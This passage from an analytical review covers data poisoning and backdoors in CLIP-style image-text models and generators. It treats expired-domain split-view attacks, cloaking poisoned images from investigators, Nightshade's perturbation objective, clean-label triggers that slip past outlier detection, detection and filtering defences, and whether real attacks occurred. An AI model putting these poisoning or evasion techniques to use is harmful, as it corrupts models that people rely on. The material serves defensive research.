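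Rewriting captions probably protects against the cheap attack better than any of the standard filters, but the protection is incomplete. Some teams may keep a share of the original captions because alt-text contains names and places that a captioning model wouldn't know, and those pairs remain as vulnerable as before. The captioning model may also contain one of the reused image encoders, so a flaw in that encoder could affect the captions for an entire dataset. An attacker could also try to fool the captioning model directly, by changing an image's pixels or putting misleading words in the image, as with the iPod note. None of these studies tested such an attack on a recaptioned web dataset.

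New captions also don't help against pictures that are accurately described. Someone who wants future image generators to draw a politician in a certain way could publish thousands of such pictures, and the captioning model would describe them correctly. This would influence the image generators, though it is hard to say whether it counts as poisoning or ordinary propaganda.

### What large developers disclose

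The steps above are documented because the datasets are open, but much less is known about the data behind the most widely used models. Hong and colleagues note that companies often don't disclose their training data, so it is unclear whether any popular commercial model has used CommonPool. Its builders intended it for academic research and asked people not to train products on it, but the licence on the dataset's table permits commercial use. Some posts on the project's GitHub page mention downloading the dataset on behalf of a company.

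The use of LAION-5B in training is better documented. Hong and colleagues list Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen as models whose makers disclosed training on subsets of it. LAION, which promotes open datasets and so has an interest in the comparison, lists many models whose makers do not disclose the composition of their data.

| Model | What is public about its training images | What remains unknown |
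|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | A crawl of a handful of websites, plus existing image datasets | Which websites, and the list of addresses |
| Google's SigLIP | WebLI, a collection that Google hasn't released | The list of addresses |
| LAION's CLIP models | LAION-2B-en, a public list | How many pictures had changed by the time of the download |
| Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Imagen | Subsets of LAION-5B | Whether newer versions still use them |
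| GPT, Claude, Gemini | Composition not disclosed, according to LAION in 2024 | The share of open-web images |
| Llama, Mistral, Gemma | Weights public, composition not disclosed, according to LAION in 2024 | The share of open-web images |

The sources support only the claims that several well-known image generators trained on LAION data and that researchers are still building datasets from public lists. They don't show that everyone still trains on LAION, or that the leading developers now rely on licensed photo archives, their users' uploads and synthetic images, as people who think the danger has passed tend to assume. Those developers may well use all of these, but they can also crawl the web, and without figures nobody outside a company can tell how much of its training data comes from strangers' pages.

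The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. These summaries could show whether a developer used a public list like CommonPool, which is what an attacker buying expired domains most needs to know. They are less likely to show whether the developer checked hashes or scored the images again after download.

### Filters designed to find poison

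Researchers have also developed defenses specifically against poisoned pairs, some applied before training and others during it. *TRACEGUARD* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a small group of poisoned examples must push the model in the same direction to have any effect. The attacker can make each pair look plausible, but the group must still share something, such as a trigger or a repeated phrase, and that leaves traces in the dataset as a whole.

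One of the six features they measure asks whether examples that are close in one form are also close in the other. For pair *i*, take the *k* pairs with the most similar images, and average the similarity between their captions and caption *i*:

*S*(*i*) = (1/*k*) Σ ⟨*t*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ⟩, summed over those *k* neighbours *j*

Here *t* is a caption's vector, and a low value is suspicious. The method also computes a second score by finding similar captions and comparing their images. The lighthouse attack shows why it needs both. The images nearest to a planted lighthouse are the other planted copies, which all have captions about apples, so the first score looks normal. But the nearest captions mostly belong to real photos of apples, which look nothing like a lighthouse, so the second score is low.

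TraceGuard ranks all the examples in several ways based on these features and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking. It uses the data to decide how much to remove, without knowing how much is poisoned. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack had at most a 1% effect on models trained on the remaining data.

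If those averages held in the LAION-400M test, about 16 of the 1,000 planted copies of a photo would remain and 22 million clean pairs would be lost. Those 16 copies would probably achieve little, since 15 images among 15 million had only a weak effect in 2021. The loss of clean data is modest for this field, where a common filter keeps only 30%. But nobody has shown that the averages hold at that scale, and finding the nearest neighbours of hundreds of millions of pairs takes a lot of computing power.

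The method also failed against some attackers who knew exactly how it works. It removed clean examples even from datasets that contained no poison, and since developers don't know in advance whether their data is poisoned, every user loses some clean data. Gupta and Passerone's detector is an ordinary classifier trained on known attacks. They suggest adding detectors as new attacks appear, so someone must discover each attack before a detector can be trained on it.

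Other methods leave the poison in the dataset and stop the model from learning it. RoCLIP (2023) breaks up suspicious pairs by matching each picture with the most similar caption from a random pool. SafeCLIP (2024) sorts the pairs into safe and risky groups and links pictures to captions only for the safe ones. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that SafeCLIP puts more than 70% of the clean data in the risky group when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. That poisoning rate is about 50 times what $60 would have bought, so the figure doesn't show how SafeCLIP would behave on a realistic web dataset.

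Zhang and colleagues refine the RoCLIP idea. A single vector for a whole picture can hide small mismatches, so they compare patches of the picture with the individual words of a caption. Each pairing of a patch *u* with a word *v* has a cost *C*ᵤᵥ, which is low when the two are similar. The method looks for the cheapest way to match all the patches to all the words, by choosing weights *T*ᵤᵥ that minimise

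Σ *T*ᵤᵥ *C*ᵤᵥ

plus a term that makes the problem quicker to solve. The picture then trains with whichever caption in the pool has the lowest total. A planted lighthouse would lose its apple caption and get the closest thing the pool has to offer. They report attack success rates of 0% in most cases, with better accuracy on ordinary images than earlier defences of this type.

Like recaptioning, this method separates a picture from the text it came with. It replaces that text with captions from other pictures, chosen by a model that is still being trained, whereas recaptioning writes a new caption for the picture itself. For a team with the budget to rewrite all its captions, recaptioning is simpler and probably better.

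It is not publicly known whether any large developer runs this kind of filter. Researchers test such filters on data they have poisoned themselves.

### Whether a private crawl removes the risk

When a company gathers its own images, attackers lose their best tool, the public list. They can't buy a domain and be sure that the company's crawler will visit it. The company also downloads each picture only once, so its filters check the same file that the model later trains on. The similarity filter would therefore work as intended on the swapped lighthouse.

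An attacker who plants a page can also write the caption, as in the 2021 experiments, because the crawler takes it from the page along with the image. But the attacker now has to get enough pages past the crawler and the filters without knowing what either will accept.

The best estimate of those odds comes from text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows content planted in public comment sections, which let an attacker reach many websites without owning any, through crawling, text extraction and filtering. It estimates the probability of inclusion at 0.15% over the whole of Common Crawl. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of Dolma 3, an open text dataset, so even at that rate planted comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies. The tests on language models showed that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to compromise a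 model.

Images may be harder to plant this way. Many comment sections don't accept pictures, and a false image-caption pair has to pass a similarity filter, which has no direct equivalent for text. So the 0.15% can't be used as an estimate for image-text data, but it does show that a crawler without a public list still collects material that strangers planted.

Private crawls also share sources. LAION and DataComp both started from Common Crawl, and if a company builds a secret dataset from the same archive, outsiders can't see what it selected but can still see the pool it selected from. Carlini and colleagues see no simple fix at that level, because there is no trusted copy of the web to compare with. They suggest that a developer could accept a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites. This would also discard most of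 the rare material that makes web data valuable.

Developers can train a model without captions. According to Gupta and Passerone, Meta trained its image-only model DINOv2 on 142 million images, selected from 1.2 billion on the web because they resembled pictures in a trusted collection. An attacker can't plant false image-caption pairs in such a dataset but could still try to influence the model through the images. Licensed photo archives limit possible attackers to people who can contribute to them. These contributors usually have accounts and get paid, so they are easier to trace than the owner of an expired domain.

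Private curation therefore hides the target list, and if the company scores the pictures it actually receives and removes near-duplicates, it also rules out the $60 attack as published. Getting planted data into the dataset then becomes a matter of chance instead of nearly certain, and an attacker can improve the odds only by planting more. The attack that Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 remains possible against anyone who downloads a public list and trains on the original captions without checking hashes.

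## Whether an attack would have been noticed

Somebody may already have used expired domains to poison a public dataset. Those domains would then have a new owner, and their images would no longer match the originals. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains with both traces in Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M and found no sign of an attack. This is less reassuring for LAION-400M, where they probably had only a small chance of finding an attack, than for Conceptual Captions, where the chance was fairly good.

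### Looking for domains that changed hands

The researchers could detect a changed image by comparing its content hash or its CLIP vector with the original's. Comparing vectors raises fewer false alarms over resized images, but it could miss a careful attacker's changes. To check whether a domain had changed hands, the researchers looked up its last purchase date in whois, the public registration record.

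The researchers still had the original files for Conceptual Captions, so they could compare both vectors and hashes. They examined every domain that hosted more than ten of the dataset's images. Comparing vectors, they found only one domain that had changed both its images and its owner. It belonged to the squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing hashes, they found two more. In both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and the site had re-encoded its pictures.

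LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original images, only their vectors. The team compared the vectors from the November 2021 release with those of images they downloaded in April and August 2022. They counted an image as changed if its similarity to the original was below 0.99, where 1 means identical. By April, 175 million images had changed. By August, the number was 183 million, spread over 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains.

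The two counts are oddly close, because websites replacing pictures at a steady pace should have produced far more changes in nine months than in five. Many of these pictures may never have changed, and small differences in how software shrank them before computing the vectors may have pushed the similarity below 0.99. Either way, this test could not separate an attacker's images from the rest.

The researchers couldn't investigate each of the 4.2 million domains, so they sampled a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still belonged to their original owners, while others were for sale or had registration records that concealed the owner. None looked malicious, and the team concluded, apparently from this sample, that it had no evidence of this attack on LAION-400M.

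### What the search could have missed

If the sample was 3,000 domains, which fits "a few thousand", it consisted of the top 700 and 2,300 drawn at random from about 4.2 million. Each domain outside the top 700 then had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being selected, and an attacker who owned ten of them would have had about a 1 in 180 chance of having even one examined.

A large buyer would have shown up in the top 700 more often. At roughly $10 a domain, the $60 needed to control 40,800 images would buy about six domains with 6,800 images each. The average changed domain had only 44 changed images, so these six would have stood out, though it isn't clear whether 6,800 images was enough to reach the top 700. But an attack on one photo needed only 1,000 images with suitable captions. An attacker who spread them over ten domains would have had 100 on each and would almost certainly have escaped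 notice.

The search of Conceptual Captions was much more thorough, but it skipped domains with ten or fewer images. In the 2021 experiments on that dataset, three planted pairs were sometimes enough to poison a model, so an attacker might have needed only a tiny domain with a few suitable captions.

Timing is a bigger limitation for LAION-400M. The last download the team compared dates from August 2022, and they published the method in February 2023, so anyone who learned of the attack from their paper could only have acted after the period they checked. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the search since then, so there is no comparable evidence for the years when an attack became more likely.

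The team also looked for only one kind of attack. Their search wouldn't detect a poisoned edit in a Wikipedia snapshot or a hacked website, whose owner stays the same. It also wouldn't detect pages that somebody had poisoned before the dataset's builders collected them, because the poisoned picture is then the original and comparing it with later downloads reveals nothing. The attack by Yao and colleagues uses false captions and doesn't change the pictures.

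An attacker who buys a domain can also hide the planted picture from investigators. A web server can send different files to different visitors, and most dataset downloads in the 2022 study carried the default signature of img2dataset. If the server sent the picture only to visitors with that signature, an investigator who opened the same address in a browser would see an ordinary photo.

A reviewer who looks at a poisoned image may not find it suspicious. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) tested data poisoning that teaches an image generator to add a company's logo to its pictures without being asked. The researchers worked the logo into existing images, then asked people and OpenAI's GPT-4o which of 25 altered images and 25 untouched originals were suitable for training. GPT-4o rejected the altered images about as often as it wrongly rejected the originals, and the human reviewers rejected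 slightly fewer of the altered images than GPT-4o did. These logos were carefully blended in. A reviewer who reads the captions would more easily spot a mismatch, such as a lighthouse captioned as an apple.

### Finding planted images by their neighbours

Software can search a dataset for planted images without knowing who owns the domains. The outlier check that Huang and colleagues tested looks for images with few close neighbours. Backdoor images share a trigger, so the model places them in a small region of their own, far from ordinary pictures. The check compares each image with a random batch of 2,048, which at a poisoning rate of 0.01% contains on average only 0.2 planted images. A planted image's nearest neighbours in the batch are therefore almost always ordinary pictures some distance away.

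Write *d*ₖ(*q*) for the distance from an image *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set *k* to 16, and the refined version of their check gives each image this score:

*SLOF*(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ *d*ₖ(*q*) / *d*ₖ(*o*), summed over the *k* nearest neighbours *o*

The name stands for simplified local outlier factor. If an image is 0.9 from its 16th neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.6 from its own 16th neighbour, the score is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. The division adjusts for some subjects being rarer than others. A photo of a rare subject is far from its neighbours, but they are probably far from theirs too, so its score stays near 1.

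The team planted ten kinds of attack in Conceptual Captions and trained CLIP-style models with two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the newer ViT-B/16. They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives results for six of the attacks. In it, "worked" means the attack success rate.

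| Attack | ResNet-50: worked | ResNet-50: AUC | ViT-B/16: worked | ViT-B/16: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch, captions changed | 100% | 99.86% | 99.8% | 96.42% |
| Square patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 97.10% | 19.0% | 71.48% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 99.85% | 12.2% | 96.59% |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 75.9% | 99.88% | 95.8% | 88.43% |
| Three triggers with three targets | 74.7% | 98.74% | 36.2% | 86.16% |
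| One chosen photo (targeted poisoning) | 100% | 99.96% | 100% | 98.51% |

The second row, known as clean-label poisoning, matters most for expired domains. The attacker adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already name the target, such as banana photos with captions about bananas. A domain buyer could do this without altering any caption, and the pictures would still match their text. With ViT-B/16, the AUC was only about 71%. To catch 95% of the planted images, a defender would have had to flag 79% of the clean ones too, which makes the check useless.

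But the attack itself worked only 19% of the time on that encoder, so the model may not have learned the trigger well enough to move those images away from the rest. That explains at most part of the check's poor result, because the warping trigger worked even less often on ViT-B/16 and the check still found it with an AUC of almost 97%. To get around the check's weakness, Huang and colleagues suggest training a ResNet-50 model for screening and then training any other encoder on the cleaned data.

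These scores seem to conflict with Hershkovitz, who writes that many leading detectors do only slightly better than chance when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. The planted share here was between 0.01% and 0.1%. The difference comes largely from the choice of detector. One method, built for ordinary image classifiers, looks for examples that the model learns unusually quickly. Its AUC on the square patch with ResNet-50 was 28%, which is worse than guessing, because it usually ranked planted images as cleaner than real ones. Another older method reached 97% on the same patch but fell to 49% when the captions stayed unchanged.

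For Conceptual Captions, the check used about one GPU-hour, but training the model that supplies the vectors took about 100. LAION has trained and released encoders on its own data, so for LAION-2B-en the training is already done. An investigator would still need the pictures LAION downloaded, since a fresh download might contain different ones. Huang and colleagues got similar results for most attacks on Conceptual 12M, but they didn't test anything near the size of LAION-400M.

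The check is better at cleaning a dataset than at proving an attack. For the square patch with ResNet-50, catching 95% of the planted images meant flagging 0.25% of the clean ones. In the team's copy of Conceptual Captions, which had shrunk to 2.3 million pairs because of dead links, that comes to about 220 planted images and nearly 6,000 clean ones. All of them can be deleted to remove the poison. When the researchers removed the 10% of images with the highest scores on a closely related measure and trained again, the square patch and the targeted attack, which had both worked every time, stopped working entirely. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than one percentage point. Finding out whether an attack took place is harder, because someone has to sort through thousands of odd pictures to find the few that were planted.

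An attacker who knows about the check can't necessarily evade it. In one test, the attacker also controlled the training and added a penalty to keep the planted images' outlier scores low. Detection still improved slightly, because images that blend in with one random batch may stand out in another.

### The birthday-cake trigger

Huang and colleagues also ran the check on Conceptual Captions without planting anything, and inspected the highest-scoring images by hand. Some were notices that read "this image is no longer available", still attached to their old captions. Others were nearly identical pictures of birthday cakes, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." The dataset contained 798 of these cake pictures, about 0.03% of the pairs, which is more than the roughly 300 planted images Carlini and Terzis had needed for a backdoor that worked half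 the time.

The team suspected that the cake had become an accidental trigger. To test this, they adapted Neural Cleanse, a method that tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger from a finished model. It searches for a pattern that moves any photo's vector towards a chosen caption when pasted onto the photo. It also searches for a mask that sets where the pattern goes, favouring small, smooth masks. When the team pasted the resulting pattern onto ImageNet test photos, their own model matched 92% of them to the cake caption. They then repeated the procedure with a public OpenCLIP ResNet-50 model trained on Conceptual 12M, which matched 99% of the photos to the cake caption.

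The comparison that supports this result is weak. To test whether the software would find a similar pattern for any caption, planted or not, the researchers ran the search twice for "a photo of great white shark" and got patterns that worked on 45% and 13% of photos. But they started the cake search from one of the cake pictures and the shark searches from random values. This gave the cake search an obvious advantage, because a photo with a cake pasted onto it does contain a cake, and the model could correctly match it to a cake caption. A fairer test would have started the shark searches from a photo of a shark. Also, the count of 798 is for Conceptual Captions, while the public model was trained on the larger dataset.

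The repeated pictures probably still made the models unusually sensitive to this cake, because the images were numerous, nearly identical and all had the same caption, much like those used to plant a backdoor deliberately. If so, a released model contained a strong trigger, and its users had no reason to notice, since the model worked normally on other pictures and few people show it that cake.

Huang and colleagues call the trigger natural, or unintentional, but they present no evidence about who uploaded the pictures or why. The most likely explanation is that one or more stock-image sites offered many versions of the same icon under a single description. People accept this innocent explanation mainly because nobody gains from making a model identify images as birthday cakes. If the 798 pictures had shown a politician or a brand of shoe, the same evidence would have looked much more suspicious,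 but it still wouldn't have proved an attack.

Defence researchers have started to address triggers that occur naturally in noisy web data. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) covers these alongside triggers that an attacker plants. A defence has to handle both, but for counting attacks, finding a trigger in a model isn't enough to show that it was attacked, because the trigger may have occurred naturally.

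### What recent reports count as known cases

Reports from 2025 and 2026 can make confirmed attacks seem common. Hershkovitz lists four prominent real-world cases, but two of them are experiments: the LAION and Wikipedia demonstration and a 2018 laboratory study. The other two are the Pravda network and Tay. The 2018 study, which Hershkovitz himself describes as a research demonstration, tested models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The researchers poisoned the training data and changed the predicted dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%.

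Hershkovitz's evidence on the Pravda network is stronger for the planting of links than for its effect on models. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to the network's sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. Hershkovitz concludes that this successfully poisons the training data of models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and he supports this by saying that the chatbots gave no warning when people asked about the network's content. But the chatbots could also have given no warning because they found the pages through live search, or because nobody had trained them to give warnings.

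All the data-poisoning entries in AISI Japan's overview of known attacks refer to research papers, including Carlini's 2021 work and what appears to be the same warfarin study. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. That claim refers to the language-model experiments with 250 documents, which are evidence that attacks are feasible, but not that anyone has carried one out.

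The closest thing to a deliberate campaign against image models is a protest by artists on the site ArtStation. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* says that they uploaded "NoAI" images to spoil future training data, and that targeted poisoning of image generators is therefore "no longer just academic conjecture." The protest shows intent, but it isn't evidence that any model changed.

None of these reports describes a case in which somebody changed a released model by planting image-text data. They support the view that no such attack has been publicly confirmed, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on much of the same research.

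### How much the silence should count

Finding nothing is evidence against an attack only to the extent that an attack would have been found. Let *p* be the probability that an attack happened, estimated before the search, and *s* the probability that the search would have found it. If the search never mistakes an innocent case for an attack, then after it finds nothing the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

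Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that someone initially puts the chance that an attack happened at 20%. If a thorough search with an 80% chance of finding an attack finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5%. That might be a reasonable figure for purchased domains in Conceptual Captions, apart from the very small ones.

For LAION-400M, suppose that one attacker in five bought large domains and had a 90% chance of being caught, while the rest had a 0.5% chance. The overall chance of being caught, *s*, is about 18%, so finding nothing lowers the estimate from 20% to 17%. For attacks after August 2022, *s* is zero, so finding nothing doesn't change the estimate.

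The same reasoning applies to the lack of a publicly confirmed attack by any method. To confirm one, somebody has to notice the strange behaviour, trace it to the training data and show that the data was planted on purpose. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 50% and 30% respectively, all three happen about 3% of the time. A 20% estimate that an attack has happened would then fall only to 19.5% after years without a confirmed case.

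The 3% figure may be too low for attacks that cause serious harm, because people would investigate them. The chance of discovery might be closer to 50%, in which case the lack of reports lowers the estimate from 20% to 11%. This is good evidence against attacks that did a lot of visible damage, but weaker evidence against targeted poisoning, because CLIP-style models make so many ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 mislabels more than a third of ImageNet photos in zero-shot use. If a filter blocks a harmless news photo, the person who posted it will probably assume the filter is bad, which is nearly always the correct explanation.

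The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against many attacks than against one. If each attack has an independent 3% chance of coming to light, ten attacks would all stay hidden about 74% of the time, and a hundred only about 5% of the time. So poisoning of image-text models is unlikely to be common already, even if each attack is hard to detect. This argument is weaker if attacks go unnoticed for a shared reason, such as nobody checking the datasets.

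An attack may well have gone unnoticed. Security companies have found malicious code in files on Hugging Face partly because they routinely scan for it, whereas only occasional research projects check image datasets for planted pictures. A new search could improve on the old one by first listing the domains in LAION-400M that have changed hands since the method became public, then downloading their pictures and comparing them with the saved vectors. Concealed registration records would still hide some purchases, but there would be far fewer than 4.2 million domains to check.

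## Who would poison image-text data, and why

Artists, protesters and propagandists have all tried to get damaging or misleading material into AI training data, but none of their known efforts targets CLIP-style models. The people with the most to gain from fooling an image-text encoder, such as criminals who want a content filter to fail, usually have quicker methods. Some might still buy expired domains as a long-term gamble. Their success would depend mostly on how likely a given download of a dataset is to be used in training a popular model, which nobody has measured.

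### Artists and Nightshade

Developers train image generators on artists' work without permission, and users can then request pictures in a named artist's style. Ben Zhao, the University of Chicago computer scientist whose lab built the poisoning tool Nightshade, gives the example of the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski. People type his name into Midjourney up to 150,000 times a month, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. Artists can ask the operators of web crawlers not to collect their work, but the operators can ignore them. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes poisoning to deter them from doing so.

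Generators like Stable Diffusion compress each picture into a compact set of numbers, its features, and learn from those features together with the caption. Nightshade changes an image's pixels so slightly that a person barely notices, while its features change a great deal. To poison the word "dog", the software takes a real dog photo with a caption about dogs and has a generator draw "a photo of a cat". It then alters the dog photo until its features resemble the cat's. Write *x* for the dog photo, *a* for the cat picture, *δ* for the change to the pixels and *F* for the part of the generator that extracts features. The software searches for the *δ* that minimises

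‖*F*(*x* + *δ*) − *F*(*a*)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(*δ*) − 0.07, 0)

LPIPS measures how different the altered photo looks to a person. The second term stays at zero until the change becomes too visible, after which α sets how heavily it counts. Altering one image took about 94 seconds on a single graphics card. A generator that trains on enough of these photos learns to connect "dog" with cat features, and draws cats when asked for a dog.

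Shan and colleagues tested this on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, and further trained three existing models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) on 100,000 pairs from LAION. They counted an attack as successful when a classifier no longer recognised the requested subject in the generated picture. With clean models, this happened less than 8% of the time. The success rate was 70–80% with 50 poisoned images and above 84% with 200. A simpler attack, putting cat pictures under dog captions, needed 500 to 1,000 images to work well.

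The experiment mixed the 100 poisoned images with only 100,000 new pairs, though the model had already seen hundreds of millions of images. About 0.1% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset often used for image generators, mention dogs. If the new pairs were similar, only about 100 of them had dog captions, so the poisoned images would have matched the clean dog images in number. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images an attack needed grew in proportion to the clean data and was about 2% of the clean images related to the subject. LAION-Aesthetics has 600 million pairs, of which about 0.1%, or 624,000, relate to dragons. If the 2% held at that size, poisoning "dragon" would take about 12,500 images. That is far more than 100, but still feasible for a large group of artists.

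The same caution applies to what Zhao calls "model implosion", in which a generator trained on enough poisoned images fails at everything. Stable Diffusion XL produced worse pictures than a generator from 2017 after the team poisoned 250 subjects with 100 images each. Those 25,000 poisoned images were about a quarter as many as the clean images in the update. Artists could reach that share only if a developer trained on a small, recent collection containing a lot of their work.

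Nightshade also does little to CLIP-style models, which are at the centre of the poisoning debate. Shan and colleagues found that its changes hardly affect the features these models extract, probably because the models respond to what a picture shows, whereas generators depend on fine detail. Zhao said, when asked, that Nightshade couldn't interfere with ordinary classifiers at all. So artists' poisoned pictures should have little effect on a CLIP-based filter or image search, even if they affect an image generator trained on the same files.

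This weakens the defences in use. A similarity filter may keep a poisoned image of a dog because its caption also says "dog". In the team's test, such a filter caught only 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. Replacing all the captions with model-written ones should stop attacks that pair a picture of a lighthouse with a caption about an apple. But it reduced Nightshade's success by less than six percentage points, because the poison is in the pixels and the new caption still says "dog".

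### Whether Nightshade has worked outside the laboratory

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, an earlier tool from the same lab, had together been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025). Most of those downloads were probably of Glaze, which Zhao said had been downloaded almost seven million times. Glaze protects an artist's style from someone who trains a private copy of a generator on ten or twenty of the artist's pictures, and it isn't meant to damage a company's model. Download counts also don't measure how many poisoned pictures people have posted.

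Timing also limits where those pictures can have gone. LAION's lists and DataComp's CommonPool come from web archives that end in 2022, and Shan and colleagues first posted their Nightshade paper in October 2023. A Nightshade picture at a new address can therefore reach a model only through a later crawl. But an artist whose picture is already on an old list can replace it with a Nightshade version at the same address, and later downloaders will receive that version. This is split-view poisoning by the rightful owner of the page, and a hash check would stop it.

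The strongest countermeasure is LightShed, which researchers in Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio presented in 2025. Because anyone can run Nightshade, they could make as many poisoned images as they liked to train a detector. The detector suppresses a picture's content and amplifies the pattern Nightshade left behind. Software can then subtract the pattern and restore something close to the original. *LightShed* reports that the detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. A later study, *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), applied LightShed to images treated with Nightshade, Glaze or both, but did not compress them afterwards. Websites routinely compress pictures, which might make the pattern harder to detect and also weaken the poison.

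*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that Glaze's protection can also be removed by adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an AI tool, and that Glaze 2.0 did not fix this. According to the University of Cambridge, the LightShed team published its method partly to warn artists. Experts told Scientific American that tools like Glaze won't protect artists' livelihoods in the long run.

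Shan and colleagues point out, though, that a developer who detects Nightshade images and discards them has done what the artists wanted, since the pictures stay out of training. To defeat the artists, the developer would have to clean the images and train on them anyway. So the tool could succeed as a deterrent without ever changing a model, but its makers could never prove that it had deterred anyone.

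Nightshade meets one of the three conditions for a confirmed attack, because people plant the images on purpose. Some of the images have probably entered somebody's training data, but nobody has shown that they have, or that a released model draws the wrong thing because of them. Nightshade's makers had trained or updated every model that it damaged.

### Protesters who want to damage AI in general

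Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, says on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which it calls a threat to the human species. Futurism reports that the campaign gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to an almost endless supply of corrupted data. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The campaign targets language models and does not involve images.

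An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the campaign's members work for large American AI companies. The claim rests on this one anonymous source, who has an interest in making the campaign look formidable. If it is true, the members are a greater threat than the links they publish, because an employee with access to a training set wouldn't have to wait for a crawler to pick up the poison. Publishing the links also helps the companies, which can follow them, study the poison and filter it out, much as LightShed was developed by studying Nightshade.

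Other protesters flood the web with misleading text, or set traps that lead crawlers through endless pages of generated junk. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an article on the subject, describes two such traps, Nepenthes and Iocaine, and a commercial one from Cloudflare. The traps are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time. Some supporters see these tactics as civil disobedience. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) places them in a tradition of workplace sabotage that includes hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* is more critical, arguing that companies filter their data heavily and that any damage would also reach people who rely on the models.

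A poisoned image-text model would give these protesters a visible failure to point to. Almost any failure would serve their purpose, so their task is easier than that of an attacker who needs the model to misread a particular photo. But their success would be harder to prove, since a small drop in performance could have many other causes. Poison Fountain's intent is clear because its founders announced it, but there is no public evidence that its data entered a finished model or made one worse.

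### Propagandists, and the difference between reading and learning

A propagandist could poison an image-text model to make a chat assistant misidentify a war photo or a content filter block an opponent's pictures. The campaigns on record, however, use text. The largest is the Pravda network, which republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators across about 150 sites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

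People often cite the Pravda network as proof that Russia has poisoned AI training data, usually based on an audit by NewsGuard, which researches disinformation. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots together repeated the stories 33.55% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time.

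But a chatbot can repeat a false story either because it learned the story in training or because it searched the web while answering and found a page from the network. The audit's figures can't distinguish between the two. NewsGuard itself wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", a phrase that Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes beneath a headline about training data. The distinction matters because a company can block a site from its chatbot's searches in an afternoon, but something the model has learned stays in its weights.

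DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl, which also supplies training text for many language models. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The number grew partly because the network's main site publishes a full directory of its pages for crawlers. Each Common Crawl release holds about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles had been in one release, they would have made up 0.002% of it.

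DFRLab tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, had learned by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned them and used older propaganda instead. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article in which RT, the Russian state broadcaster, made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

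The model could not reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from its "Reliable Russian News" site. Common Crawl archived most pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, without their text, because the sites loaded it with a script that the crawler doesn't run. DFRLab concludes that the success of such operations depends a good deal on chance.

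The RT article is the best evidence so far that propaganda has entered a released model's training data, but it is weak evidence of an attack. RT wrote the article for human readers, and a model that can recite it when given its first sentence doesn't necessarily repeat its claims when asked about Ukraine. The failure with Doppelgänger is also hard to interpret, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and could learn a claim from scattered pages without memorising any of them.

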